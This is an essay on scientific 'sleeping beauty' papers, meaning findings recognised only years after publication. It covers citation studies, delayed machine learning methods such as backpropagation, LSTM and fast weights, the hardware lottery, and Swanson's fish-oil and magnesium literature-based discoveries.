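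Francis Peyton Rous's tumour virus is also a mixed case. In 1911 Rous filtered the cells and bacteria out of an extract from a chicken's tumour and injected the extract into a healthy chicken, which developed cancer. He could not isolate the virus responsible. His work was recognised only after 1951, when researchers isolated a virus that causes leukaemia in mice, and he received a Nobel Prize in 1966. A full explanation required better virology. However, other laboratories could have tried the same experiment on other tumours with the equipment Rous had, so resistance or lack of interest may explain part of the delay.

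Some papers go unused until a field needs them. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published data on the friendships in a karate club that split in two. Almost nobody noticed until Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used the data to check a method for finding groups within networks, after which the club became a standard example in network science. Before that field formed, few people needed a shared example, and other networks with a known split could have served them as well. Yet by the test, the data lacked only attention. Methods for dividing a network into groups existed by 1980, and Zachary had used one to predict how the club would split, so the imagined reader could have tried others on his data.

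A need can appear suddenly. Miura and colleagues found more sleeping beauties in research on COVID-19 than in any other field, because the pandemic revived older studies of the related diseases SARS and MERS. One of these studies, from 2008, describes what the SARS virus does to the brains of mice. It had 26 citations by the end of 2019 and 306 when the team wrote. Researchers evidently had little trouble finding the paper once they needed it.

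Eugene Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index resembles these cases only in its citation curve. Its citations rose steeply around 2000, when a debate over the journal impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles) and the new field of network science led people to Garfield's work. By then, Garfield had long since built the index, and people were using it daily.

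### Distance between fields

People may also miss an idea because it belongs to another field. Rodriguez-Esteban's *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022) finds that new discoveries in biomedicine are more likely to combine facts that are close together in the literature. He suggests that researchers may simply use whatever facts are nearest.

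Ke and colleagues traced the citations of the 1,000 most extreme sleeping beauties and assigned every paper to a field by its journal. For about 80% of these sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields. Papers with lower beauty coefficients got a clearly smaller share of their citations from other fields. This seems to strongly support the view that field boundaries cause neglect.

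Miura and colleagues, by contrast, found that revivals stayed within one field slightly more often than ordinary citations did. They paired each of their sleeping beauties with a prince, and in 70.6% of the pairs both papers belonged to the same field when the prince appeared. Among random citations matched by year, the figure was 61.8%.

The conflict is smaller than it appears, because Ke's team counted all the citations a paper received, while Miura's team looked at only one citation. A specialist may revive a paper from their own field, and many outsiders may then cite it.

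The teams also defined fields differently. Ke and colleagues counted a chemistry journal and an engineering journal as separate fields, even if both publish on water purification. Miura and colleagues used an algorithm to group papers that are densely connected by citations. A rarely cited paper has few connections to determine its group, and one of them may be its link to the prince. That link could put both papers in the same field. This would happen less often with the papers that random citations tend to point to, because those are well cited and have more connections.

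Their definition of a prince also matters. It is the paper published within five years of the awakening that later authors most often cite together with the sleeping beauty. Papers cited together are likely to be on similar topics. For the green fluorescent protein, the method pairs a 1974 paper on the jellyfish with a 1996 paper on brighter variants of the protein, so it misses Martin Chalfie's step from jellyfish to bacteria and worms. The method found the accepted prince in only four of ten known cases.

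Finally, the papers in Ke's study are more extreme and go back to 1900, while those in Miura's start in 1970. A paper needs a very high citation peak to rank in the top 1,000 of 22 million, and a method used in many fields is more likely to reach one. Broad use may be part of why these papers rank so high, but it may not be why people neglected them. Ke's result is good evidence of which fields use extreme sleeping beauties, but neither study shows how often field boundaries kept usable ideas from the people who needed them.

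Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research*, approached the question from the other end, by asking whether papers that draw on distant fields are recognised later. They scored the references of each paper with the formula

$$RS=\sum_{i\neq j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

where p_i is the share of references to field i and d_ij is the distance between fields i and j. If half of a paper's references are to biology and half to mathematics, at a distance of 0.8, the score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. Two closer fields, at a distance of 0.2, would give 0.1.

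The most interdisciplinary 5% of papers reached their citation peak after 8.6 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for the least interdisciplinary 5%. Among papers from the 1970s, the most interdisciplinary 10% were 25% more likely to become sleeping beauties than the least interdisciplinary 10%, after adjusting for factors such as team size, journal and the authors' record. The later peak persisted among prominent authors and prestigious journals, so obscurity doesn't explain it. Both effects are small, though, because a year and a half is short compared with a wait of decades, and the chance of becoming a sleeping beauty is still very low after a 25% increase.

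Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 1976 paper by Derek de Solla Price on preferential attachment, the tendency of well-cited papers to attract more citations. The paper went almost unnoticed for 20 years, which Price attributed to its heavy mathematics. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed the same mechanism for many kinds of networks, and citations of Price's paper soon rose steeply. A reader who knew the paper could have applied it to the web as soon as data on the web's links existed, so at least the last few years of the delay seem to be due to a lack of attention.

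Papers that draw on unusual combinations of sources may also be recognized more slowly. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* reports that such papers are nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to be disruptive, which means that later authors cite them without citing the work they built on. The pattern takes ten years or more to become clear. Part of that delay comes from the measure, since later authors tend to drop the older references anyway.

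Sometimes researchers know two papers well and still take years to connect them. Zhao and colleagues examined 940 million pairs of papers that others had cited together, and found 1,196 pairs that were rarely cited together for at least ten years and then cited together often. Only 128 of the 1,267 papers in these pairs were sleeping beauties themselves, so for most of the papers, only the connection came late. That is encouraging for literature-based discovery, but some of the connections may have made sense only after a later theory or experiment.

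### Whether industry notices first

Companies have a motive to look for useful results that academics neglect. In *Sleeping beauties cited in patents*, Van Raan (2017) notes his earlier finding that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science are oriented towards applications. He then found that patents had cited 16% of the sleeping beauties in physics, 35% in chemistry, and 29% in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4% of all papers.

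Patents cite sleeping beauties about as often as other successful papers. Comparing them with all papers is misleading, because these sleeping beauties all eventually received at least 50 citations in ten years. Van Raan also collected 77,420 papers from the same fields that received that many in the first ten years after publication. Patents had cited 22,522 of those papers (29%) and 262 of the 1,021 sleeping beauties (26%), though some sleeping beauties were counted in more than one field.

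Inventors were also slow to find sleeping beauties. Those published from 1992 to 1994 received their first patent citation after 10.2 years on average, about when scientists also took them up. Papers that scientists had recognised at once received theirs after 6.5 years.

In medicine, the evidence at first seems to favour industry. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, studied 5,247 papers that scientists had neglected for five years. Patents cited 663 of them, and almost half of those (313) were first cited in a patent during the five years of neglect. That proportion rose from about 25% for papers from the 1980s to 70–80% for those from the 2000s.

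This rise is probably exaggerated. The patent data end in 2016, so a paper from 2007 had less than ten years to attract a patent citation, while one from 1980 had 36. Late first citations to the newer papers are missing, which raises the share of early ones. The number of patents also grew over the period. An early patent citation also doesn't show that inventors were ahead of scientists, because a paper could have up to five scientific citations in its first five years and still count as neglected. Van Raan and Winnink caution against concluding that technological recognition increasingly comes before scientific recognition.

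The 313 papers, about 6% of the total, are still evidence for the second premise. An inventor or a patent examiner considered them relevant when scientists were hardly citing them, so at least some probably contained something usable before their own field took it up. The true proportion of such papers could be much higher, because many usable results never appear in a patent.

### How much each cause contributes

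Nobody has measured what share of delays comes from a lack of attention and what share from missing complements. Zhao and colleagues list their eight causes but don't estimate how common each is. Mir and Ausloos describe most of the early sociological work as qualitative, and Stent argued largely from examples in his own specialty. Ke and colleagues write that fully explaining what awakens a sleeping beauty would require examining papers case by case.

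Researchers could improve on this by drawing 100 sleeping beauties at random and asking specialists in each field when someone could first have used the result. They could then estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what share lacked only attention. The specialists would sometimes disagree about the dates, but even a rough figure would be better than anecdotes.

The anecdotes probably make complements look more important than they are in general. Most concern famous papers that waited for decades, often in physics or chemistry, where a theory may need an experiment that nobody can yet perform. Delays of five to ten years are far more common, but few people write histories of them. Lack of attention could well play a larger part in these shorter delays, though a machine would also save fewer years on each paper.

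## Ideas that waited in machine learning

In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, several methods behind today's systems waited between 16 and 32 years. We might have expected shorter waits than in physics or chemistry, because a new method needs little more than a computer and some data. Many of the people involved have described what they knew at the time, which makes it easier to tell whether they overlooked an idea or could not use it.

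### Counts in computer science

In *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science*, Dey, Roy and colleagues (2017) examined 178,383 computer science papers that had at least 20 citations by 2011. They called a paper a sleeping beauty if its yearly citations, averaged over five-year windows, stayed below 20% of their eventual peak for its first ten years. They found 5,086 sleeping beauties (2.85% of the papers), of which 518 awakened more than 30 years after publication.

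The rule compares a paper's early citations with its own later peak, so a paper can qualify without having been neglected. The team checked that none of its sleeping beauties had more than 50 citations in the first ten years. But a paper cited four or five times a year for a decade wasn't really neglected, and van Raan's thresholds would exclude it. The count also depends heavily on the rule here. When the team applied two other published methods to the same papers, one identified 38,570 (22%) as sleeping beauties and the other 169,209 (95%).

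Machine learning papers became sleeping beauties about as often as computer science papers in general. The rate was 0.23% in machine learning and pattern recognition and about 0.25% in computer science as a whole (5,086 of more than two million papers). In algorithms and theory it was 0.69%. Dey and colleagues suggest that algorithm papers become sleeping beauties more often because other fields later find uses for their methods. These percentages include papers with fewer than 20 citations, so they are not comparable with the 2.85%.

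Some of the study's examples are doubtful. One is the 1965 paper on the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into its frequencies, which engineers adopted within a few years. Another is a 1998 proposal for giving some internet traffic priority over the rest. The study lists it under 1978, and that error alone would make it seem neglected for 20 years. The citation data also end in 2011, one year before neural networks became the leading method for image recognition, so the study misses any older papers revived by that change.

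A later study covers AI alone. In *Identifying Potential Sleeping Beauties Based on Dynamic Time Warping Algorithm*, Hu, Chen and Cui (2023) compared the citation curves of 5,245 highly cited AI papers with that of Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, which didn't receive more than 20 citations in a year until its 66th year. They classed the 1% of papers with the most similar curves as sleeping beauties, which gave 52 papers, or the top 5% by a looser standard, which gave 262. Because these percentages are fixed, like the cutoff that Miura and colleagues used, the counts don't measure how common neglect is in AI.

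### How far back AI papers look

Researchers who seldom read old papers are likely to miss old ideas. In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Singh, Rungta and colleagues analysed about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. About 62% of the works cited came from the previous five years. The share that was at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021. The team calls this "citational amnesia", a tendency not to cite enough good and relevant older work. They acknowledge that only expert readers could judge whether the missing work was good or relevant.

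The number of old works cited per paper fell less sharply than their share, because reference lists grew by about 42% over the same seven years. A paper with 20 references in 2014 would have cited about six old works, while a comparable paper in 2021 would have had 28 references, about five of them old. The share fell mainly because authors cited more new work.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, compared about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. Between 2013 and 2022, the average age of a cited work fell from 10.9 to 6.15 years in natural language processing and from 10.9 to 7.6 in machine learning, but rose from 13.0 to 14.2 in algorithms research. They attribute the fall to the speed of AI research, not to bias. Growth in the number of papers could explain much of it. The number of natural language processing preprints rose about 32-fold in those nine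 years, doubling roughly every 1.8 years. In a field that keeps growing at that pace, half of all papers are less than two years old, so even an author who picked references at random would cite mostly recent work.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Citation Amnesia* (2024). Using a database of about 240 million papers, they found that the share of citations to work more than ten years old had fallen in many fields since the 2010s. By 2023 it was 12.8% below its peak in language processing and 5.5% below in machine learning. To adjust for growth, they divided the average citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers, and the decline remained. But dividing by a growing number exaggerates any decline that growth causes, so this adjustment can't rule out growth as the cause.

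The newest figures are from a narrow specialty. *Reward models* are programs that score a language model's answers so that it can learn from the scores. Researchers had already been building *evaluation metrics*, which also score text, for many years. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), the works cited in 2025 papers on reward models were 3.6 years old on average, and about 62% were less than two years old. The average in papers on evaluation metrics was 5.0 years. In this specialty, the newer papers may be neglecting a specific older literature, the work on evaluation metrics.

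Peer review may encourage researchers to favor recent work. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that reviewers gave papers with older references lower marks for empirical novelty, though not for technical novelty. This correlation may arise only because papers on fashionable topics have both newer references and more new results.

Language models might instead draw attention to older work. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports that models tend to choose older references than human authors do, especially when contrasting one work with another, where the gap was 2.8 years for GPT-5.1 and 3.1 years for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This may only be because the models' training data stop some time before the present, or because the models favour papers that were already famous. Neither tendency would do much to revive an idea that hardly anyone has cited.

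### Six delayed methods

| Idea | Published | Took off | Years | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 16 | somebody to apply it to neural networks |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 2012 | 32 | labelled pictures, fast chips, training techniques |
| Long short-term memory | 1997 | 2014 | 17 | data and computing power |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 26 | networks too large to run in full |
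| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 5 | a better training method, and people to look for it |
| Fast weights | 1991 | 2021 | 30 | a need to process very long texts cheaply |

The years are approximate. Each take-off year is the date of one prominent paper, and most of these ideas had some users before then.

### Backpropagation

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable *weights*, adds them up and passes on a result. Training the network requires knowing how a small change in each weight would affect its error. One could measure this by changing one weight at a time and running the network again, but a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs.

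Backpropagation gets all the answers from one forward run and one backward pass. It starts at the error and works back, calculating the influence of every intermediate quantity from the influences of the quantities that depend on it:

$$\bar u_j=\sum_{i}\bar u_i\,d_{ij}$$

Here ū_j is the influence of quantity j on the error, the sum covers all quantities i that use j directly, and d_ij is the rate at which i changes with j. Suppose j feeds into two quantities whose influences are 3 and −1, and which change with j at rates of 2 and 4. The influence of j is then 3 × 2 + (−1) × 4 = 2. Griewank (2012) explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that the whole calculation takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for one forward run, however many weights there are.

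Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, thought of the method in 1970 as a way to estimate how rounding errors build up in long computations. He published some of the results in English in 1976, but did not present them as a way to calculate such influences with little computation, and few people noticed. Griewank, who rediscovered the method himself in 1987, lists several others who found it independently, including chemical engineers and circuit designers in the 1960s.

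Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation for neural networks in 1971 but could not get it published until about 1982, according to *backstory of backpropagation*, an online history. David Rumelhart reinvented it that year without knowing of any earlier work. His 1986 paper in *Nature* with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way form useful internal representations of their data, and the method spread quickly.

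Until 1986, the delay was mostly due to a lack of attention. Neural network researchers had wanted a method like backpropagation since the early 1960s. Bernard Widrow, who built some of the first networks, recalled that his group "would have given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop". One obstacle was that their units switched abruptly between two outputs, whereas backpropagation needs units that respond smoothly. But smooth units required no invention, and at least the simplest networks of the mid-1980s were small enough to train on computers from the 1970s. A reader who knew both literatures might have shortened the delay by ten years.

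That reader would have had to combine findings, since searching alone would probably have failed. A search for ways to train neural networks would not have returned a paper on rounding errors.

Researchers who learned of the idea also did not always use it. When Rumelhart described backpropagation to Hinton in 1982, Hinton objected that the network would settle on a mediocre solution and went back to a rival method of his own. He later asked his research group for volunteers to program backpropagation, and none of the ten students agreed. Terrence Sejnowski tried it straight away in 1983 and found it ran about ten times as fast as Hinton's method.

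After 1986 everyone in the field knew about backpropagation, yet neural networks fell out of favour again until about 2012. This second wait was longer than the first, and better knowledge of the literature would not have shortened it.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network detects the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. A 5 × 5 filter slides across the image and responds wherever a certain pattern appears, such as a vertical edge, and later layers combine these responses into larger shapes. The filter needs only 25 weights. If each pixel of a 256 × 256 image were connected to each unit in an equally large layer by its own weight, that layer would need about 4.3 billion.

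Kunihiko Fukushima described a convolutional network in 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one by backpropagation to read handwritten digits from American mail, and banks later used similar networks to read cheques. Most computer vision researchers nevertheless preferred features designed by hand until a convolutional network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

AlexNet depended on several things that had only just become available. The network had eight layers and 60 million weights and ran on two consumer graphics processors, according to the reading list of Bau Lab, a university research group. These chips, designed for video games, perform many simple calculations at once. AlexNet also needed ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers found better ways to set the initial weights, a simpler type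 of unit that kept the error signal from fading in deep networks, and *dropout*, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

Someone who had read all the research by 2000 would have known Fukushima's and LeCun's papers but lacked the photographs and suitable chips needed to apply them. By 2011, Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland was already winning smaller image contests with convolutional networks on graphics processors, so lack of attention can explain perhaps two or three years of the 32-year delay.

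### Long short-term memory

Some networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in an internal state. For such a network to learn that the first word of a passage matters for the hundredth, the error signal must travel back through about a hundred steps. The signal shrinks to about 0.003% of its original size if each step multiplies it by 0.9, but if each step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable.

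In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed long short-term memory, or LSTM, which keeps information in a memory cell. In the form that became standard, the cell's content at step t is

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t$$

where g_t is new information, i_t controls how much of it enters, and f_t controls how much of the old content remains. All three depend on the input, and the network learns how to set them. While f_t is close to 1, both the memory and the error signal pass through many steps almost unchanged. The original version had no f_t, so the cell could not forget. Schmidhuber's group added this part a few years later.

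The same group and its former members kept working on the method in the 2000s, mainly for handwriting and speech. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google used LSTM to translate English into French. They trained the system on 12 million pairs of sentences, which took about ten days on eight graphics processors. Bau Lab notes that the system came close enough to the best existing translators to show that neural translation was feasible.

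Nobody could have run that experiment in 1997. Smaller experiments were possible, and more people might have tried them if they had taken recurrent networks seriously, so neglect explains some of the delay. But a literature search probably would not have changed much, because specialists already knew the paper and one research group was promoting it energetically.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts consists of several networks, the experts, and a gating network that decides how much each should contribute to the answer for a given input x:

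$$y=\sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

E_i(x) is expert i's answer, and g_i(x) is the share the gating network assigns to it. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton published the method in 1991. They trained the experts and the gate together, so each expert came to specialise in certain inputs.

In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google set all but a few of the experts' shares to zero for each input, so the computer had to run only those few experts. If a layer has 64 experts of equal size and uses two at a time, it stores 32 times as many expert parameters as it uses for each input. Many large language models now work this way.

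Hinton co-wrote both papers, so the 2017 team already knew about the idea. The need for it had grown since 1991. Networks were small then, and a computer could easily run every expert, so skipping some would have saved little computation. The 2017 team also had to stop the gate from sending almost everything to the same few experts, and to spread the experts over many processors. Somebody could probably have built a sparse version a few years earlier, but for most of the 26 years it would not have been worth the trouble.

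### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, a program mixes a real picture x_0 with random noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As t increases, a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the picture gradually disappears. A network learns to recover the picture from its noisy versions. To create a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time.

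Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models in 2015, borrowing the mathematics from physics. Most researchers working on image generation were then using generative adversarial networks, published the year before, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon developed a closely related approach to diffusion in 2019. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel generated images comparable in quality to those from adversarial networks. They simplified the training so that the network only had to predict the noise added to an image, and they used a U-Net, a type of network that keeps fine spatial detail. Bau Lab points out that the U-Net was designed in 2015 to mark out cells in microscope images.

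Of the six cases, this one perhaps best supports the view that the idea lacked attention. The principle and the U-Net had both been published by 2015, and adversarial networks ran on the same chips. Faster chips helped, since a diffusion model runs its network many times for each picture. But an AI reader that pointed to the 2015 paper in 2016 would have saved four years at most, and only if somebody had then done the experiments that led to the better training method.

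### Fast weights

The weights of an ordinary network change during training and then stay fixed. In work from 1991, Schmidhuber proposed that one network should rewrite the weights of another while reading its input, so that these *fast weights* serve as a short-term memory. For each item, the first network produces a key k (what to file the item under) and a value v (what to store). It adds their product to a table of weights W, and it can later look up the stored value with a query q:

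$$W_t=W_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=W_t\,q_t$$

This looked like a curiosity until researchers began to struggle with the cost of Transformers. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the type of network behind most current language models. Its attention mechanism compares each word with all the earlier ones, which takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 words and four times as many for 20,000. In 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues showed that the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text if one drops a certain step from the calculation. Leaving out a scaling factor, the result of this *linear attention* is

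$$y_t=\sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i^{\top}q_t)=\Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)q_t$$

The sum in brackets is the table W_t, as Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber pointed out in 2021. So the field seems to have re-derived the old idea, starting from the Transformer.

The older literature did then contribute something. A table that only ever adds entries eventually becomes overcrowded, and Schlag and colleagues replaced the simple addition with a correction:

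$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The network first looks up the value the table holds for the key, then moves that value a fraction β of the way towards the new one. This is the *delta rule*, which Widrow and Marcian Hoff used to train their networks around 1960.

For most of the 30 years, fast weights had no use. From 2017 until 2021 there was a need for them, but hardly anyone made the connection, so better reading could have saved up to four years. An AI system could have helped, since it would only have had to notice that two formulas were the same.

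### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) coined the term *hardware lottery* for when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. On this view, good ideas can look like failures for decades, and increasingly specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to try. One of her examples is the capsule network, an image-recognition design whose operations run poorly on chips built to multiply large tables of numbers.

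Convolutional networks fit this account well. The video game market funded the chips that made them practical, which was lucky for AI research. A blog post from SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, contrasts AlexNet's two graphics processors with DistBelief, a Google system of the same year that used tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores. The two systems did different jobs, so the comparison is loose, but an idea that needs a data centre will attract fewer people than one that runs on a gaming computer.

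Luck helped LSTM at first but later worked against it, because its design was a poor fit for graphics processors. It has to read a sequence in order, which leaves most of the processor idle, whereas a Transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. This is one reason Transformers replaced it.

The other cases fit less well. Backpropagation did not need special hardware before 1986. Diffusion models ran on the same chips as the adversarial networks they displaced. Mixtures of experts suited graphics processors rather poorly, because sending each input to different experts breaks up the large, regular calculations that these chips do best. Engineers accepted this because the method saved so much computation.

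*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) argues directly against Hooker. It argues that successful methods adapt general principles of intelligence to the available chips, and that brains apply much the same principles on very different hardware. On this view, hardware may determine which version of an idea wins without determining which ideas are good. The essay acknowledges that it states its thesis more strongly than its author believes it, but it reasonably explains why several lines of research ended up with large networks that learn by prediction.

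Successful ideas also shape hardware. Dean (2022), who led much of Google's AI work, describes how deep learning's early successes prompted engineers to design chips that suited it even better than graphics processors did. These chips help later methods that resemble deep learning and put others at a further disadvantage. Benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare methods, could have a similar effect. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that researchers tune a method more once it becomes fashionable, which improves its results whether or not it was better to begin with.

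All such claims are hard to judge because nobody knows how the losing methods would have done with equal support. A poor result from 1995 is therefore weak evidence of how the same method would perform today.

### Who deserves the credit

Schmidhuber has argued for many years that the best-known figures in deep learning receive credit for other people's inventions. He credits Linnainmaa with backpropagation, and *Who invented backpropagation?* also cites Alexey Ivakhnenko, who from 1965 trained networks with many layers by adding one layer at a time. When Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, Schmidhuber published a long critique of the citation. He holds that an inventor should get credit for inventing a method and a populariser for popularising it, and that anyone who reinvents something should say so once they find out.

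Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports Hinton's reply that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that Rumelhart had found it independently, long after people in other fields had. Hinton did claim to have clearly shown that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and he said that this had made it popular.

Schmidhuber and Hinton hardly disagree about the facts. Schmidhuber's rule for assigning credit seems fair, and Hinton concedes that the 1986 paper failed to cite earlier inventors because its authors did not know of them. But the question of lost time depends more on what a reader could have done with the earlier publication. *backstory of backpropagation* usefully grants Linnainmaa "priority but no paternity", since his work came first but neural network research did not develop from it.

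An early statement of an idea may also be far from a working system. Frank Rosenblatt's 1962 book on neural networks describes connections that skip layers, networks with feedback, and networks that link pictures with sounds, all of which later became important. But Rosenblatt had no effective way to train more than one layer, so a reader in 1970 could have done little with these ideas. The book also contains much that led nowhere, and readers could tell which parts were worth reading only after later work succeeded. An AI that matched modern methods with old papers would probably find many such precursors, most of which would not have helped anyone develop those methods sooner.

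Schmidhuber's case is stronger for fast weights. The 1991 work contained the update rule, and anyone who looked it up in 2018 could have used it almost unchanged.

### Revivals in 2025

The delta-rule version of fast weights reached large language models in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, published in October, use refined forms of it in three quarters of their attention layers and ordinary attention in the rest. Both models are also mixtures of experts, so they combine the delta rule, which dates from about 1960, with fast weights and mixtures of experts, which both date from 1991.

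Researchers have also extended diffusion from pictures to text. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion may have lost the hardware lottery, because the industry has optimised its chips for Transformers. But a text diffusion model can be a Transformer. One example is LLaDA, which Shen Nie and colleagues published in February 2025. It has eight billion weights and runs on ordinary graphics processors. It learns to fill in words hidden at random, and generates text by filling in a blank passage over several steps. Its results were comparable to those of Meta's Llama 3, a conventional model of the same size.

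People proposed all of these revivals without having to search for the ideas. Diffusion was already the standard method for generating pictures. Specialists in linear attention had known about the link to fast weights since 2021, but the delta rule updates the table one word at a time, which is slow on a graphics processor. In 2024 Songlin Yang and colleagues found a way to process many words in parallel, which made the rule fast enough for companies to use in large models.

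## Text mining for hidden connections between papers

Medicine has a much larger literature than machine learning, divided among specialists who seldom read each other's journals. From the 1980s on, Don Swanson searched it for undiscovered public knowledge, mainly published findings that nobody had combined. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues explain that such knowledge can also lie in an article nobody alive has read, or in an unnoticed match between a hypothesis in one article and a test of it in another. Malliaraki and Berditchevskaia, of the British foundation Nesta, note that missed connections multiply as fields split into subspecialties.

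### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks, usually in the cold, in which blood stops flowing to their fingers or toes. In 1986 Swanson, a physicist by training, proposed treating the syndrome with fish oil. He reached this idea by what researchers now call the ABC method, in which A is a substance, C is a disease it might affect, and B is something that links the two.

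1. He searched for articles on Raynaud's (C). According to *EpiphaNet*, which describes a later search tool, a few reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red blood cells unusually stiff. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds a third link, that patients' platelets tended to clump together.
2. He searched for articles on these properties of blood (B) whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some reported that fish oil in the diet (A) made blood less viscous, red cells more flexible and platelets less likely to clump.
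3. The articles on fish oil and those on Raynaud's did not cite each other, and none covered both subjects. So it seemed that nobody had yet drawn the conclusion that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's.

Swanson and Smalheiser later automated part of this work in a program called Arrowsmith. The user searches for two sets of articles, and the program lists the words and phrases that appear in the titles of both. A person still has to judge which of these terms could refer to steps in a biological mechanism.

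Three years after Swanson's proposal, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reported a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took capsules of fish oil or olive oil and then exposed their hands to cold. After six weeks, patients on fish oil lasted a median of 46.5 minutes before an attack, up from 31.3 minutes at the start. Among patients with no underlying disease, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The trial supports Swanson's hypothesis, but the groups were small.

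Little research followed. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) found only five articles on fish oil and Raynaud's. Three were about text mining, one was the trial, and one reported no significant effect in patients with a blood disorder.

In 1988 Swanson proposed that magnesium could relieve migraine, after finding eleven indirect links between the two literatures. Clinical trials later supported him, according to *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), an overview by Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools. He also revived a neglected paper. H. Vosgerau had reported in a German journal in 1973 that injections of a magnesium compound quickly ended migraine attacks in ten patients. In *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011), Swanson counted two citations of this paper in its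 first 15 years and 14 in the ten years after he discussed it. Vosgerau's paper and two other early papers on the subject that Swanson examined received about 57 citations in total in those ten years, all but two from articles that also cited Swanson. His article was therefore very probably the prince, although most definitions of a sleeping beauty would require more than 14 later citations.

Swanson guessed that doctors had ignored Vosgerau's paper because too little was known in 1973 about how magnesium could affect migraine. By 1988 that knowledge existed, but nobody had put it together.

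*How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, a critical essay, points out that Swanson had both Raynaud's and migraine himself. He had good reason to read about them and some idea of what might matter, so his successes are weak evidence of how often an unguided search would find anything.

### Too many candidates

Suppose articles on a disease mention 40 possible links, and articles on each link mention 100 substances. That gives 4,000 chains from the disease to a substance. If half of them lead to a substance that another chain has already reached, 2,000 candidates remain. At 15 minutes each, a specialist would need 500 hours to review them, or about three months of full-time work. For 1,000 diseases, there would be two million candidates.

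Swanson counted 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances in the index of the medical literature, which makes over 300 million possible disease-substance pairs. In a small experiment he tried 846 pairs, most of them chosen at random, and looked for subjects with few articles and few citations. Nine pairs qualified, but four involved magnesium or migraine, which he had added as a benchmark. His health failed before he could find out whether any of the other five was worth reviving.

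Wren analysed 12.9 million medical records and explained why almost everything connects to everything else. A few terms occur alongside a vast number of others. For example, "blood" appears in 17.5% of the records. Through such terms, a search can get from nearly any disease to nearly any substance, and a ranking by the number of shared links puts vague terms like "females" near the top. Wren therefore scored each link by how much more often two terms occur together than they would by chance:

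$$M_{AB}=\frac{P_{AB}}{P_A\,P_B}$$

If two terms each appear in 10% of abstracts, chance alone would put them together in 1%. If they appear together in 5%, the score is 5. For each chain from A through B to C, Wren took the lower of the two scores, treating a chain as only as strong as its weaker link. He then averaged these scores over all the chains between A and C.

This made the top of the list more specific but ranked Swanson's discoveries lower. Among the candidates for Raynaud's, fish oil fell from 1,025th by number of shared links to 1,512th by Wren's score. Magnesium fell from 166th to 458th for migraine. Later systems do much better. The one in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* ranks magnesium first using only records from before 1988, but its designers knew which answer they were looking for. Elicit notes that for more than three decades researchers mostly judged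 new methods by whether they could reproduce the same few discoveries.

### Word embeddings

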